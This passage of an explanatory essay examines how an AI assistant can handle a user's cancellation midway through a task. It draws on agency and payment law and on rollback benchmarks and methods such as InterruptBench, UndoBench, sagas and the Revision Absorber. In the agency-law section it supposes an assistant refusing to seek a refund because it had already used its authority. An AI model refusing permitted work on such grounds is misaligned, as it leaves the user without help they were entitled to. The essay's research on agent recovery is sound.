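
So section 204 mainly protects the human agent from having to pay. An AI assistant that books a hall in the user's name owes the hall nothing, so the second illustration applies. The user can withdraw the assistant's authority to pay the balance, but the hall can still claim the balance from the user. The first illustration would matter if the company that runs the assistant had paid the hall from its own account and planned to charge the user later, because the company, like B, would have money at risk.

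Section 208 of the Act protects outsiders. The end of an agent's authority takes effect for the agent only when the agent knows of it, and for third persons only when they know. In one illustration, a principal posts a letter of revocation and the agent sells the goods before it arrives. The sale is binding and the agent earns the commission. Likewise, the hall can go on treating the assistant as the user's agent until it learns that the authority has ended. Section 210 ends the authority of sub-agents along with the agent's, subject to the same rule about knowledge. If the assistant had handed the catering to a second AI agent, it would need to tell that agent that its authority had ended.

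This comparison is limited for several reasons. An AI agent has no commission or savings to protect. The excuse about the letter is also weaker, since a message reaches software in seconds. If the model doesn't see the message until it has finished its current series of steps, that is because developers chose how often it checks. These rules also decide who bears a loss and which deals stand, whereas the assistant has to decide what to do next. Where section 204 bars revocation, the user can't make an authorised payment unauthorised by changing their mind, but they can still tell the assistant to ask for the money back. An assistant that refused because it had already used its authority would be claiming a protection meant for agents who could be left owing money.

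Two of the Act's other rules apply better to an AI assistant. Section 207 allows a principal to revoke authority by conduct, for example when an owner who has authorised an agent to let a house lets it personally. Likewise, if the user books a different hall at 16:30 without telling the assistant, the assistant should treat that as a cancellation. Section 209 requires an agent to take reasonable steps to protect the interests in its care when the principal dies or becomes of unsound mind. The Act doesn't extend this duty to ordinary revocation, but the duty is a useful model for an assistant whose instruction has ended before a refund deadline has passed.

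### How well AI agents follow a retraction

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether AI agents can cope when a user interrupts them. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum, a map and a code-management site. They used a language model to rewrite each task so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too demanding, and to write a later message correcting it, then checked the results by hand. In the retraction version, the first request contains an extra requirement and the later message drops it.

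For each task, the agent first carried out the original request from start to finish, so that the researchers knew how many actions it took. They then replayed that run, inserted the user's message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from there. A comparison run never received the message, but the researchers judged it by the same final goal. These are the success rates for retraction, worked out from the paper's counts:

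| Model | Without the retraction message | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 13% | 19% |

All six models did better when they were told about the change, but only the best succeeded on more than half the tasks. All date from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. Each model also did worse with the message on five to ten tasks, which it completed only without it. The scores without the message are surprisingly high, given that the researchers meant every retraction to change the correct answer. In a fair number of tasks, then, the extra requirement probably made no difference, or the agent had ignored it.

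One failure in the paper resembles the team-day problem, although that user added a requirement. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user asked it to start from a different place. In the successful run, it changed the map's "From" field and recalculated before answering. In the failed run, it may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the field and reported times for the wrong route. An assistant makes the same error if it agrees that the team day is off but leaves the printing order in the queue.

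InterruptBench doesn't test undoing, however. Zou and colleagues say their interruptions "do not invalidate progress already made". A retraction in the benchmark is like telling the assistant, while it is still comparing halls, that the hall no longer needs parking. That makes the task easier, and all six models took fewer actions on average when they received the retraction, with Opus 4.5 going from about 20 to 12. Cancelling the team day at 16:40, by contrast, creates new work, including a refund to claim and fifteen people to write to. The benchmark's messages also specify which requirement to drop, so the agent never has to choose between readings. A test of cancellation would have to let the agent pay the deposit first, send it only "cancel that", and then score what it reversed and whether the user had wanted it reversed.

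## Stopping what is pending and sorting what has happened

The printing order should not go out at 17:00 under any of the five readings, so the assistant can stop it at 16:40 without knowing which one the user meant. A wrong guess does little harm, because the assistant can queue the order again at 16:55 if the user only objected to the hall, whereas letting an unwanted order go out costs €300. If the queue offers a hold as well as a delete, a hold is better because it keeps the order's details.

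An instruction like "sort everything out" can leave other things running besides queued orders:

- scheduled jobs, such as a reminder to all 14 colleagues at 9:00 the next morning
- work that the assistant has handed to a second agent, such as comparing bus companies
- standing rules, such as one that forwards every reply about the team day to the caterer

A standing rule is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any queue until a reply arrives, perhaps next week. The assistant should also stop whatever produces orders before it clears the existing ones. If it empties the print queue while a second agent is still working, that agent can add a new order a minute later. The second agent may read a message telling it to stop too late, so the assistant has to wait for confirmation or cut off the agent's access to the payment and mail tools.

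### When stopping halfway is worse

Suppose that by 16:40 the assistant had moved the team day in seven of 14 colleagues' calendars. If it stops there, half the team expects the old date and half the new one. It would be better for everyone to have the same date, whether old or new. A database migration, in which a program converts stored records from one format to another, has the same problem on a larger scale. The software that uses the database is written for one format or the other, so it may fail if the migration stops halfway.

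Half-finished changes are also hard for AI agents to repair. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, gave agents office and IT tasks in simulated systems and made something fail partway through a change. Four tasks allowed this kind of failure. Agents that simply tried again, or used either of two other standard recovery methods, recovered in none of 933 trials. Agents that checked the state of the system before trying again recovered in one task of the four. In that task a new version of a cloud service was already running but received no traffic yet, so the agent could find it in a public catalogue and switch the traffic over. The other three went wrong in different ways:

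- The version-control program Git had left a lock file behind, which blocked the next attempt.
- A file upload had stopped between parts, and the check could not see the parts that had arrived, so the agent uploaded them again.
- A database migration had partly created a table, and the database's catalogue did not match it.

Nobody in these trials asked the agents to stop, but an agent that obeyed a cancellation at the wrong moment would probably leave the same kind of mess.

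The assistant should therefore go to the nearest consistent state. That normally means going back, since the user has withdrawn the instruction, so it would move the seven calendar entries back to the old date. But a migration that nobody can reverse may have to finish. Almost any task looks half-finished to the agent carrying it out, so this exception should apply only if the halfway state is worse than both the state before and the state after. A booked hall without printed programmes harms nobody, so the printing order doesn't qualify. The steps that finish a change also shouldn't commit the user to anything new, and the assistant should tell the user straight away that something is still running and why.

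### Who decides when it is too late

Whether an effect is still pending depends on the system that receives it, and payment law has unusually exact rules about this. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers, mostly by businesses. Under New York's text of section 4A-211, published by the New York State Senate as *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a cancellation works if the bank receives it early enough to have a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. A bank accepts an order, roughly, by sending the money on or crediting the payee. The cancellation must also pass any security procedure the bank requires, unless the bank agrees to waive it. An assistant with the credentials to pay but not to cancel could therefore miss the deadline.

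After acceptance, a cancellation needs the bank's agreement or a rule of the transfer system that allows it. If the money has already gone on to another bank, the first bank must also cancel the order that it sent. Once the payee's own bank has accepted, even its agreement isn't enough without one of these grounds:

- nobody authorised the payment
- it duplicates an earlier one
- it went to someone who had no right to it
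- it was larger than the payee was entitled to receive

The list does not include a change of mind. A user could ask to cancel the second payment if the assistant paid the hall twice, but not because they no longer want the hall. The assistant may already need to ask why the user wants to cancel, and the answer can determine whether cancellation is possible.

If an accepted order is cancelled, the code treats the acceptance as null, and nobody has any right or duty based on it. This is annulment in the sense of the French contract cases, and here too it comes with a rule on getting the money back. The payee's bank can recover the payment as far as the law on mistake and restitution allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a sender whose bank agrees to a late cancellation must cover the bank's losses and reasonable legal fees, even if the cancellation fails. An assistant that requests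 late cancellations just in case therefore exposes its user to these costs.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), sets an earlier limit. Under Article 80, users cannot revoke a payment order once their own bank or payment provider has received it. If they have agreed a later date for the payment, they can revoke it until the end of the business day before. So if the assistant tells the bank on Monday to pay the hall's balance on Friday, the user has until the end of Thursday. If it tells the bank at 16:00 to pay a printer at 17:00 the same day, the exception gives the user no time to revoke the order. If the user pays through a separate service that starts payments on their behalf, they cannot revoke the order once they have consented to the payment. After these limits, users can revoke the order only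 if the provider agrees, and the provider may charge for it if the contract allows.

The printing order is easy to stop because it is still in the assistant's own queue. If the assistant had sent the €300 payment to the bank at 16:00 with a 17:00 start, it would look just as pending on the user's screen, but the user would need the bank's agreement to stop it. Under the directive, the hall deposit became irrevocable when the bank received the payment, but the user can still get €900 back because the hall has promised a refund. The refund is a new payment by the hall, so the bank's rules on revocation don't apply to it.

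The EU is preparing to replace these rules with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), a note by a payments specialist. In early November the regulation was not yet law, because the Parliament still had to complete its second reading. Its measures should start applying 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency report from the day of the vote. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 66 Irrevocability of a payment order* (2023), kept the rule that a user cannot revoke an order the provider has received, though negotiators have worked on the text since. The 2015 directive remains in force until the new rules apply.

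### When the assistant doesn't know whether it happened

Sometimes the assistant can't tell whether an effect is pending or complete. For example, it asks a payment service to charge €1,200, and the connection drops after the charge goes through but before the confirmation arrives. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. The assistant can't distinguish it from a charge that never went through, and if it tries again, the user may pay twice.

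The main study in UndoBench tests this situation on 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and a database migration. Sah and colleagues ran each task in pairs that differed only in whether an acknowledgement was lost. They used two small open models, two software frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 2,880 pairs. Agents completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. In the pairs where they did so, they also succeeded with the fault 46.7% of the time. Agents told simply to try again produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials.

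The figures varied a lot between tasks because the receiving systems differed. Naive retrying never duplicated the database migration, since the database rejected a second copy. In five other tasks, the receiving system did not recognise repeats, and every retry method produced duplicates every time or nearly every time. One common remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Keys raised recovery only from 43% to 53% of eligible pairs, because three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised them. In a later test where all 12 services recognised keys, recovery reached 97%.

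Checking before retrying was a separate experiment that the researchers added afterwards, using two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. For faults that struck before the change, they ran the check on all 12 tasks, and it did about as well as simply trying again (77% against 78%). The table covers the four tasks that can also fail halfway, and gives the share of eligible pairs in which the agent recovered, according to when the fault struck:

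| Method | Before the change | Halfway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking whether a change went through before trying again helps a great deal when it did and only the confirmation is missing. If nothing has happened yet, checking adds nothing, because trying again is safe.

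UndoBench tests recovery from faults, not cancellation, and its agents are still trying to produce the original effect. Its main study also used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind current assistants. Size alone doesn't seem to improve recovery, though. Over all 12 tasks, the two commercial models completed 79% of runs without a fault but recovered in only about 21% of eligible pairs when they simply tried again, which is worse than the small models. Stronger models might check without being prompted, but the study doesn't test that.

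The lesson about checking first also applies to cancellations, because a cancellation request can get lost too. Suppose the assistant withdraws the printing order at 16:41 and the connection drops. If it assumes the withdrawal worked instead of checking the queue, the user may pay €300 at 17:00. Repeating a withdrawal is usually harmless, unlike repeating a payment, but the assistant should still check the queue, because a success message for the second request might only mean that there was nothing left to withdraw. Sah and colleagues say a benchmark should cover faults that occur partway through undoing something, which is the failure type on their list closest to a cancellation, but they haven't tested it yet.

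### Classes of completed effects

Once nothing is pending, the assistant has to sort what has already happened. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put agents' actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further act leads to an acceptable state. Their examples are correcting an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.
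- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that has no backup.

"Idempotent" usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the formula in their definition expresses that. But setting a flag also fits the formula, and it changes the world. Their explanation, that the world stays as it was, is therefore the one to use.

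From these classes they derive a principle about changes of mind. If an earlier action conflicts with what the user now wants, the agent can't avoid some cost when the action is compensable, and can't satisfy the new request in full when it is irreversible. No planning method can change this. The proof is short because each case follows from a definition, but the principle helps to set expectations. So at 16:40 no assistant can get the full €1,200 back on the hall's terms.

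The paper also proposes a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and uses it to predict how many costly actions the agent will take. The prediction works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An assistant with five tools, two of them reversible, has a ratio of 0.4, so the formula predicts at least 60 costly actions in 100 steps. If the assistant edits the planning page 97 times and pays, emails and deletes once each, it takes only three costly actions.

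Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes. Their scheme has a separate place for effects that someone could undo, but not the agent alone:

| Class | When it applies | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can return exactly | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further act leads to an accepted equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Compensable |
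| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | None |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Irreversible |

They also attach a default policy to each class, from acting freely at R0 to never acting without authorisation at R4. An action qualifies for R1 only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made beforehand.
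- Whoever is undoing the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes is not enough on its own, because the assistant may not have permission to restore the old state it records. The planning page meets the first two conditions, since it keeps its versions and the assistant can edit it. The condition about outsiders is harder to check. If the caterer has seen the page and bought food for the new date, the assistant can still restore the old text, but doing so won't undo the purchase.

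### Whether an email can be undone

The two schemes differ on a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and their rules never allow a lower class while the action remains a disclosure. Colleagues may not count as outsiders, but the caterer does, so the team-day email is R4. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) offer a third scheme in *POLAR*, a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. They treat a cancellation fee as a loss that remains after compensation, and give every external side effect a reversibility score of zero.

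It is reasonable to call the email either compensable or irreversible, because it had more than one effect. It told fifteen people a new date, and a correction can largely fix that, since what matters is which date they act on. But if the hall's price was confidential, no later message will make the caterer forget it.

Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its worst effect, and Kang and colleagues score a whole sequence by its weakest step. This is sensible when deciding whether an agent should act without asking, but it loses information once the action has been taken. An assistant that labelled the whole email R4 might conclude that nothing could be done and leave fourteen colleagues with the wrong date. After a cancellation, the assistant should therefore sort effects instead of actions, and may need several entries for one email.

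### How far the labels can be trusted

An assistant will rarely sort effects from scratch. It is more likely to look up a label that someone has already given to each tool, so the quality of those labels matters. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. The draft labels, which they made with AI assistance, are distributed like this:

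| Draft label | Share of the registry | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 62.1% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 5.8% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3.4% | 18 |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 7.3% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21.5% | 115 |

Most tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, 56.7% are R4 and only 31 are fully restorable. Agents use some tools far more than others, so these counts don't measure the share of an agent's actions that are irreversible. The software also puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4, which is cautious but would make an unfamiliar calendar tool look as dangerous as a public post.

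Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. Sufi's ratings are not independent of the draft labels, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Agreement might well have been lower with blind reviewers.

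The disagreements cluster in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of the 34 draft R0 labels and 30 of the 34 draft R4 labels. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept its label, while fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might see a change and who can undo it. People apparently agree more easily on what is harmless or final than on what can be undone, and this middle part of the scale matters most when an assistant is asked to cancel something.

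Tool makers can also mark their tools in MCP as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes for the 481 tools that allowed a comparison. The resulting classes matched the registry's for 363 tools, were stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. No combination of marks leads to R2, because the marks cannot show that a further act could make up for an effect. An assistant that relied on them could tell that booking a hall is risky but not that cancelling before 18:00 brings back €900.

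### Restoring the old state can erase later work

Even a correct R1 label doesn't make every way of undoing safe. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. In some tests somebody else had changed the file after the agent. They compared three methods on four versions of the file:

| Later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the two sets of changes |
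|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Leaves the file alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

All four versions gave the same result every time. Restoring the saved copy brings back exactly what was there before, so the method looks successful, but it also deletes a paragraph that a colleague has added since. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, so it can identify who made each change unless the changes overlap. If the software could not save a copy before the edit, it blocked the edit.

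Restoring the planning page can cause the same problem. Suppose a colleague added the team's food allergies to it at 15:30. If the assistant restores the version from before 14:00, the old date comes back but the allergies disappear. The assistant should change back only the date and place. If the colleague has rewritten those lines, it should leave the page alone and tell the user.

In their Git tests, an undo could remove the wrong commit. Git stores work as a sequence of saved changes called commits, and the usual way to undo the latest one is to step back by one. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. A check prevented this by refusing to undo unless the latest commit was still the agent's. In a different test, the agent committed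 in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. Stepping back restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was under way, which counts against the tool's R1 label.

The database program SQLite produced similar cases:

- When the agent created a table and then dropped it, the database returned to its earlier state, except that one type of table left an empty internal table behind.
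- If someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, dropping the table deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed.
- An update to existing data became final before the tool reported back, so a later rollback command did nothing. With the old value saved, the researchers could write it back on condition that nobody had changed that row since. Otherwise the command changed nothing and the newer value survived.

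Closing a browser tab may or may not destroy the unsaved text in it. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, text in plain text boxes came back complete in Chromium and Firefox but was gone in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor but recovered text that the page had stored at every keystroke. The researchers used different methods to control the browsers, so the browser may not fully explain the differences. But an assistant can't tell from a label on the "close tab" action whether the text is recoverable.

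Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular claims, using small artificial files and only one person or program writing at a time. The cases don't show how often such losses happen in real offices, or what happens if a colleague saves a change while the assistant is restoring a file. But the losses are simple enough that an assistant should expect them wherever people share a document.

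### The five effects at 16:40

The deposit shows that a class may apply only until a certain time. Zhai and colleagues' examples would put the deposit in two classes, as a settled payment and as a booking that can be cancelled for a fee. The second class is the better guide until 18:00. The sign-up sheet, like the email, needs two entries, because the file is gone but colleagues still know whether they wanted to come.

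| Effect | Class at 16:40 | Waghmare and Sufi's class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning page | Reversible | R1, if no outsider has seen or acted on it | A colleague's later edit, which a full restore would erase |
| Hall deposit | Compensable: €900 back, €300 lost | R2 | At 18:00 the refund ends, and only the hall's goodwill is left |
| Email: the new date | Compensable by a correction | R4 for the whole email | People making plans before the correction arrives |
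| Email: the price | Irreversible if confidential | R4 for the whole email | Whether the hall minds the caterer knowing |
| Sign-up sheet: the file | Irreversible | R4 | A forgotten copy turning up |
| Sign-up sheet: the names | Compensable in part | R3, since colleagues have to reply | How many people answer |
| Printing order | Pending | None yet | At 17:00 it goes out, and the printer's terms apply |

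## Undoing and compensating

Suppose the user has made clear that the whole team day is cancelled and that everything should be undone as far as possible. The assistant has already stopped the printing order. It can reverse some of the remaining effects, offset others and do nothing about the rest. Database engineers dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s, and the main methods for AI agents build on their solution.

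### Sagas

A database normally treats a job as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the job fails halfway, the database puts the old values back. To make this safe, it stops other jobs from using the data until the job ends, which is fine for short jobs but not for ones that take hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions run to make up for the steps that did.

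Each step T therefore needs a compensating action C. If a saga has five steps and the fourth fails, the database runs

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

The fourth step needs no compensation, because it is a short transaction and the database removes any partial changes. The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an assistant books a hall and then a coach to take people there. If it cancels the coach first and is then interrupted, the user still has the hall, as they did before the assistant booked the coach. If it cancels the hall first and is then interrupted, the user may be left with a coach but no hall.

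Compensating for an action differs from restoring the earlier state, because other people may have acted in the meantime. Say a theatre has 40 free seats, an assistant books one, and other customers then book five, leaving 34. Cancelling the assistant's booking should bring the number to 35. Restoring the saved figure of 40 would let the theatre sell five seats twice. Restoring a saved copy of a planning page can likewise erase a colleague's later edits.

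Korth, Levy and Silberschatz described compensation as ranging from ordinary undo to actions designed for a particular application. Colombo and Pace reviewed the theory in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (2013) and found many competing formal systems but no accepted standard. They point out that reversal is often impossible once a system interacts with the real world. Gray (1981), a database researcher, compared transactions to contracts. He wrote that a contract can be annulled only if it was illegal, and that people correct a bad one through further transactions, including legal redress. By that standard, a user who has merely changed their mind can ask only for compensating actions.

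A compensating action can also fail. If the assistant tries to give up the hall at 17:50 and the hall's website is down, the saga has no further fallback. Microsoft's *compensating transaction* guidance for software developers recommends recording progress so that the system can resume where it failed, and making each step safe to repeat. If only a person can fix the problem, the system should raise an alert that explains what went wrong. This advice works best when there is no deadline for compensating. Here the refund ends at 18:00, so the assistant needs to alert the user while there is still time to telephone the hall.

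Strict reverse order would also work badly for the team day. The assistant deleted the sign-up sheet after sending the email, so it would start with the sheet and wait for 14 colleagues to reply. By the time it reached the hall, the refund would probably be gone. Cancelling the hall doesn't depend on the sheet, so the assistant can do that first. It should also correct the email before asking for names, because colleagues need to know the date before they sign up again. In general, an assistant should order repairs first by what each depends on, then by deadline.

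### Sagas for AI agents

Unlike a programmer writing a saga, who knows the steps in advance, an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person or a system has to find the right compensating actions afterwards.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents. In its example, a language model drafts an itinerary from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back. Once the user approves it, agents make five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. Models lose track of details in long conversations, so the system keeps a record outside the model's working text. The record holds each booking's inputs and outputs, confirmation number, cancellation deadline and dependencies on other bookings. If a flight falls through, the system can use this record to cancel the hotel and train that depended on it.

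Chang and Geng promise that a failed job leads to a "coherently compensated return to the original state". But their compensating action for a flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees", which leaves the traveller with less money than before. Their experiments use planning problems, such as getting a family home in time for Thanksgiving dinner, where a rollback changes a schedule and requires no refund. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, are more careful and promise to roll back or compensate only "recoverable effects".

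*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to handle recovery in place of the model. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes everything in the log in reverse order. Tool makers can declare in advance which tool reverses another, for example that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", and the software asks a model only when nobody has declared a pair.

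| Decision | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| What to do next | The model plans in advance and writes code for the plan | The agent decides step by step |
| Which tool compensates which | The model | The developer or tool maker, otherwise the model |
| What to feed into it, such as a booking number | The model | The developer or tool maker, otherwise the model |
| The order of undoing | Fixed rule | Fixed rule |

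When RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original action as having had no side effects, which is risky. Perera and colleagues explain that the software would otherwise raise an error whenever a program printed something, since there is no way to "unprint". On the team day, however, if RAC found no tool for unsending an email or recovering a deleted file, it would treat the two most permanent actions as harmless, skip them and carry on. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts any unknown tool in the irreversible class, which is a much safer default for a cancellation, even if it produces some false alarms.

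RAC has other limitations when a user cancels an instruction. It always rolls back everything, so it can't cancel only the printing. In the published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails, and the user gets an error. If the correction to the colleagues didn't go through, the assistant would never deal with the hall, even though the two are unrelated. RAC also reacts to errors, so a developer would have to connect it to the user's "cancel that".

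The hardest test by Perera and colleagues comes close to the team-day problem. In the "Grand Rollback", an agent books flights for three people one at a time, and the system always refuses the third booking, so the agent has to cancel the other two. The researchers ran each method three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC succeeded twice and SagaLLM once. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three times. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the stronger model didn't solve the problem. RAC also depended on the model, because in most of these tests the researchers let a model find the compensating tools instead of declaring them.

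An AI can also compensate too much. In a scheduling task with a permanently broken machine and no spending limit, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original may behave differently. A needless cancellation does almost no harm in a simulation, but the hall charges €300 for one.

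### The Revision Absorber

These systems start from a failure. The Revision Absorber, which Zhai and colleagues propose in the same paper as their four classes of action, starts from a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. It has three steps:

1. *Find the earliest conflict.* The algorithm goes through the agent's actions from the beginning and looks only at those that are compensable or irreversible. For each, it asks a language model whether the action still fits the revised request, and stops at the first that doesn't.
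2. *Undo from there.* It goes through that action and every later one, reversing the reversible ones and compensating the compensable ones. For irreversible actions it calls a fallback, which Zhai and colleagues name but don't define.
3. *Replan.* It cuts the agent's working text back to the point just before the conflict and makes a new plan from the current state of the world.

If the agent has taken n actions and rolls back to the point after action k, the cost is

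AdaptCost = C_comp + C_waste

C_comp is the cost of the compensating actions, and C_waste is the cost of the discarded work from steps k + 1 to n. Zhai and colleagues measure both in abstract units, so for the team day somebody would have to decide how many discarded steps equal one euro.

Some of this cost, the hall's €300 fee, is unavoidable under the principle that Zhai and colleagues derive from their classes. The assistant can still increase the total by missing the deadline or cancelling more than it needs to.

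Their theorem covers the avoidable part. It states that rolling back to just before the earliest conflict is the cheapest choice, given three assumptions:

- A stretch of past work fits the new request if all its compensable and irreversible actions do.
- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never reduces the amount of wasted work.

If the agent rolls back less, the conflict remains. If it rolls back more, the cost is at least as high. The proof claims the cost is strictly higher, which doesn't follow from the assumptions, but the result still holds if the costs are equal. The result also means that the agent only needs to find the first conflict, without estimating any costs.

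The assumption about past work fails on the team day. The assistant edited the planning page before it paid the deposit. The scan skips the page, because anyone with access can easily reverse an edit, and finds its first conflict at the deposit. The algorithm then gives up the hall, sends a correction and calls the undefined fallback for the sheet, but leaves the new date on the page. The new plan might correct the page, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that it will. The assistant can easily fix this by checking reversible actions for conflicts too. That takes more calls to the model, but an afternoon's work on a team day involves so few actions that the extra calls hardly matter.

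The theorem also covers only how far back to go, not which actions to undo. Suppose the assistant hired a band for the new date after paying the deposit, and the user now wants to drop the hall but keep the date. Rolling back to before the deposit would cancel the band as well. Cancelling only the hall would be cheaper, but the theorem doesn't cover that option.

Cutting back the working text that the model reads could cause a third problem. If the assistant opened the sign-up sheet before deleting it, that text may hold the only remaining copy of the names. The assistant should save its log before anything shortens the text.

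### How the Absorber did on cancellations

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on StreamBench, a set of simulated office tasks. The agent plans an event, arranges a trip, or writes and publishes a report, in 12 to 15 steps. The user's change arrives straight after the first action that the agent can't simply reverse, such as sending out a proposal. Another language model then scores the result from 1 to 5 according to how well it fits the revised request. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, or 144 for each of seven methods. These are the results for the five main ones:

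| Method | Score, all changes | Score, cancellations | Steps thrown away, cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that knew from the start | 3.79 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 3.46 | 14.1 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 2.94 | 0.9 |
| Carry on with the new request, no rollback | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 2.06 | 0 |

Across all types of change, the Absorber scored about as well as a full restart and discarded far less work. It helped less with cancellations, where it beat simply carrying on by only 0.14 points, compared with 0.80 when the user tightened a requirement, for example by setting a budget limit. The gain was smaller only for added requirements, at −0.03. The Absorber also trailed the other two methods by more on cancellations than on any other type of change, scoring 0.52 points below a full restart and 2.00 below the agent that knew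 about the change from the start.

Zhai and colleagues call cancellation the easiest change for all methods, because it doesn't conflict with anything the agent has done and only requires a follow-up notice. That explains why an agent that knew about the cancellation from the start scored almost full marks, since it had less to do. It doesn't explain the Absorber's 2.94, which is lower than its scores for added requirements and changed priorities. It is also inconsistent with their description of the benchmark, in which every change contradicts an action the agent has already taken.

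A more likely explanation is the same gap that leaves the planning page unchanged. By the time the user's change arrives, the agent has spent eight steps searching and drafting things such as a budget and a guest list. The Absorber normally keeps all of this work, including any draft that still contains what the user has just cancelled. A full restart clears it, which means discarding 14 steps. Zhai and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also give no margins of error for each type of change. If they divided the runs evenly among the types, each score comes from about 29 runs, so the 0.14 gain could easily be chance, though the 2.00 gap could not.

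Rolling back helped less with weaker models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber averaged 2.07 over all types of change, while an agent that ignored the user altogether got 2.08. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a weaker model can't make a coherent new plan after the rollback.

StreamBench is easier than the team day in two ways. A cancellation drops one requirement and leaves the rest of the task in place, and the change arrives after a single costly action, whereas by 16:40 the assistant had paid a deposit, sent an email and deleted a file. Zhai and colleagues also tested other timings, using a scripted stand-in for the model. When the change came after the agent had taken every costly step, all the methods, including the full restart, scored between 2.89 and 3.11.

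### Getting back to an earlier state by hand

Every tool in StreamBench comes with a label and a matching way to undo it, but many real systems can be used only through a screen. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. An assistant would have to work this way if the hall took cancellations only through a web form.

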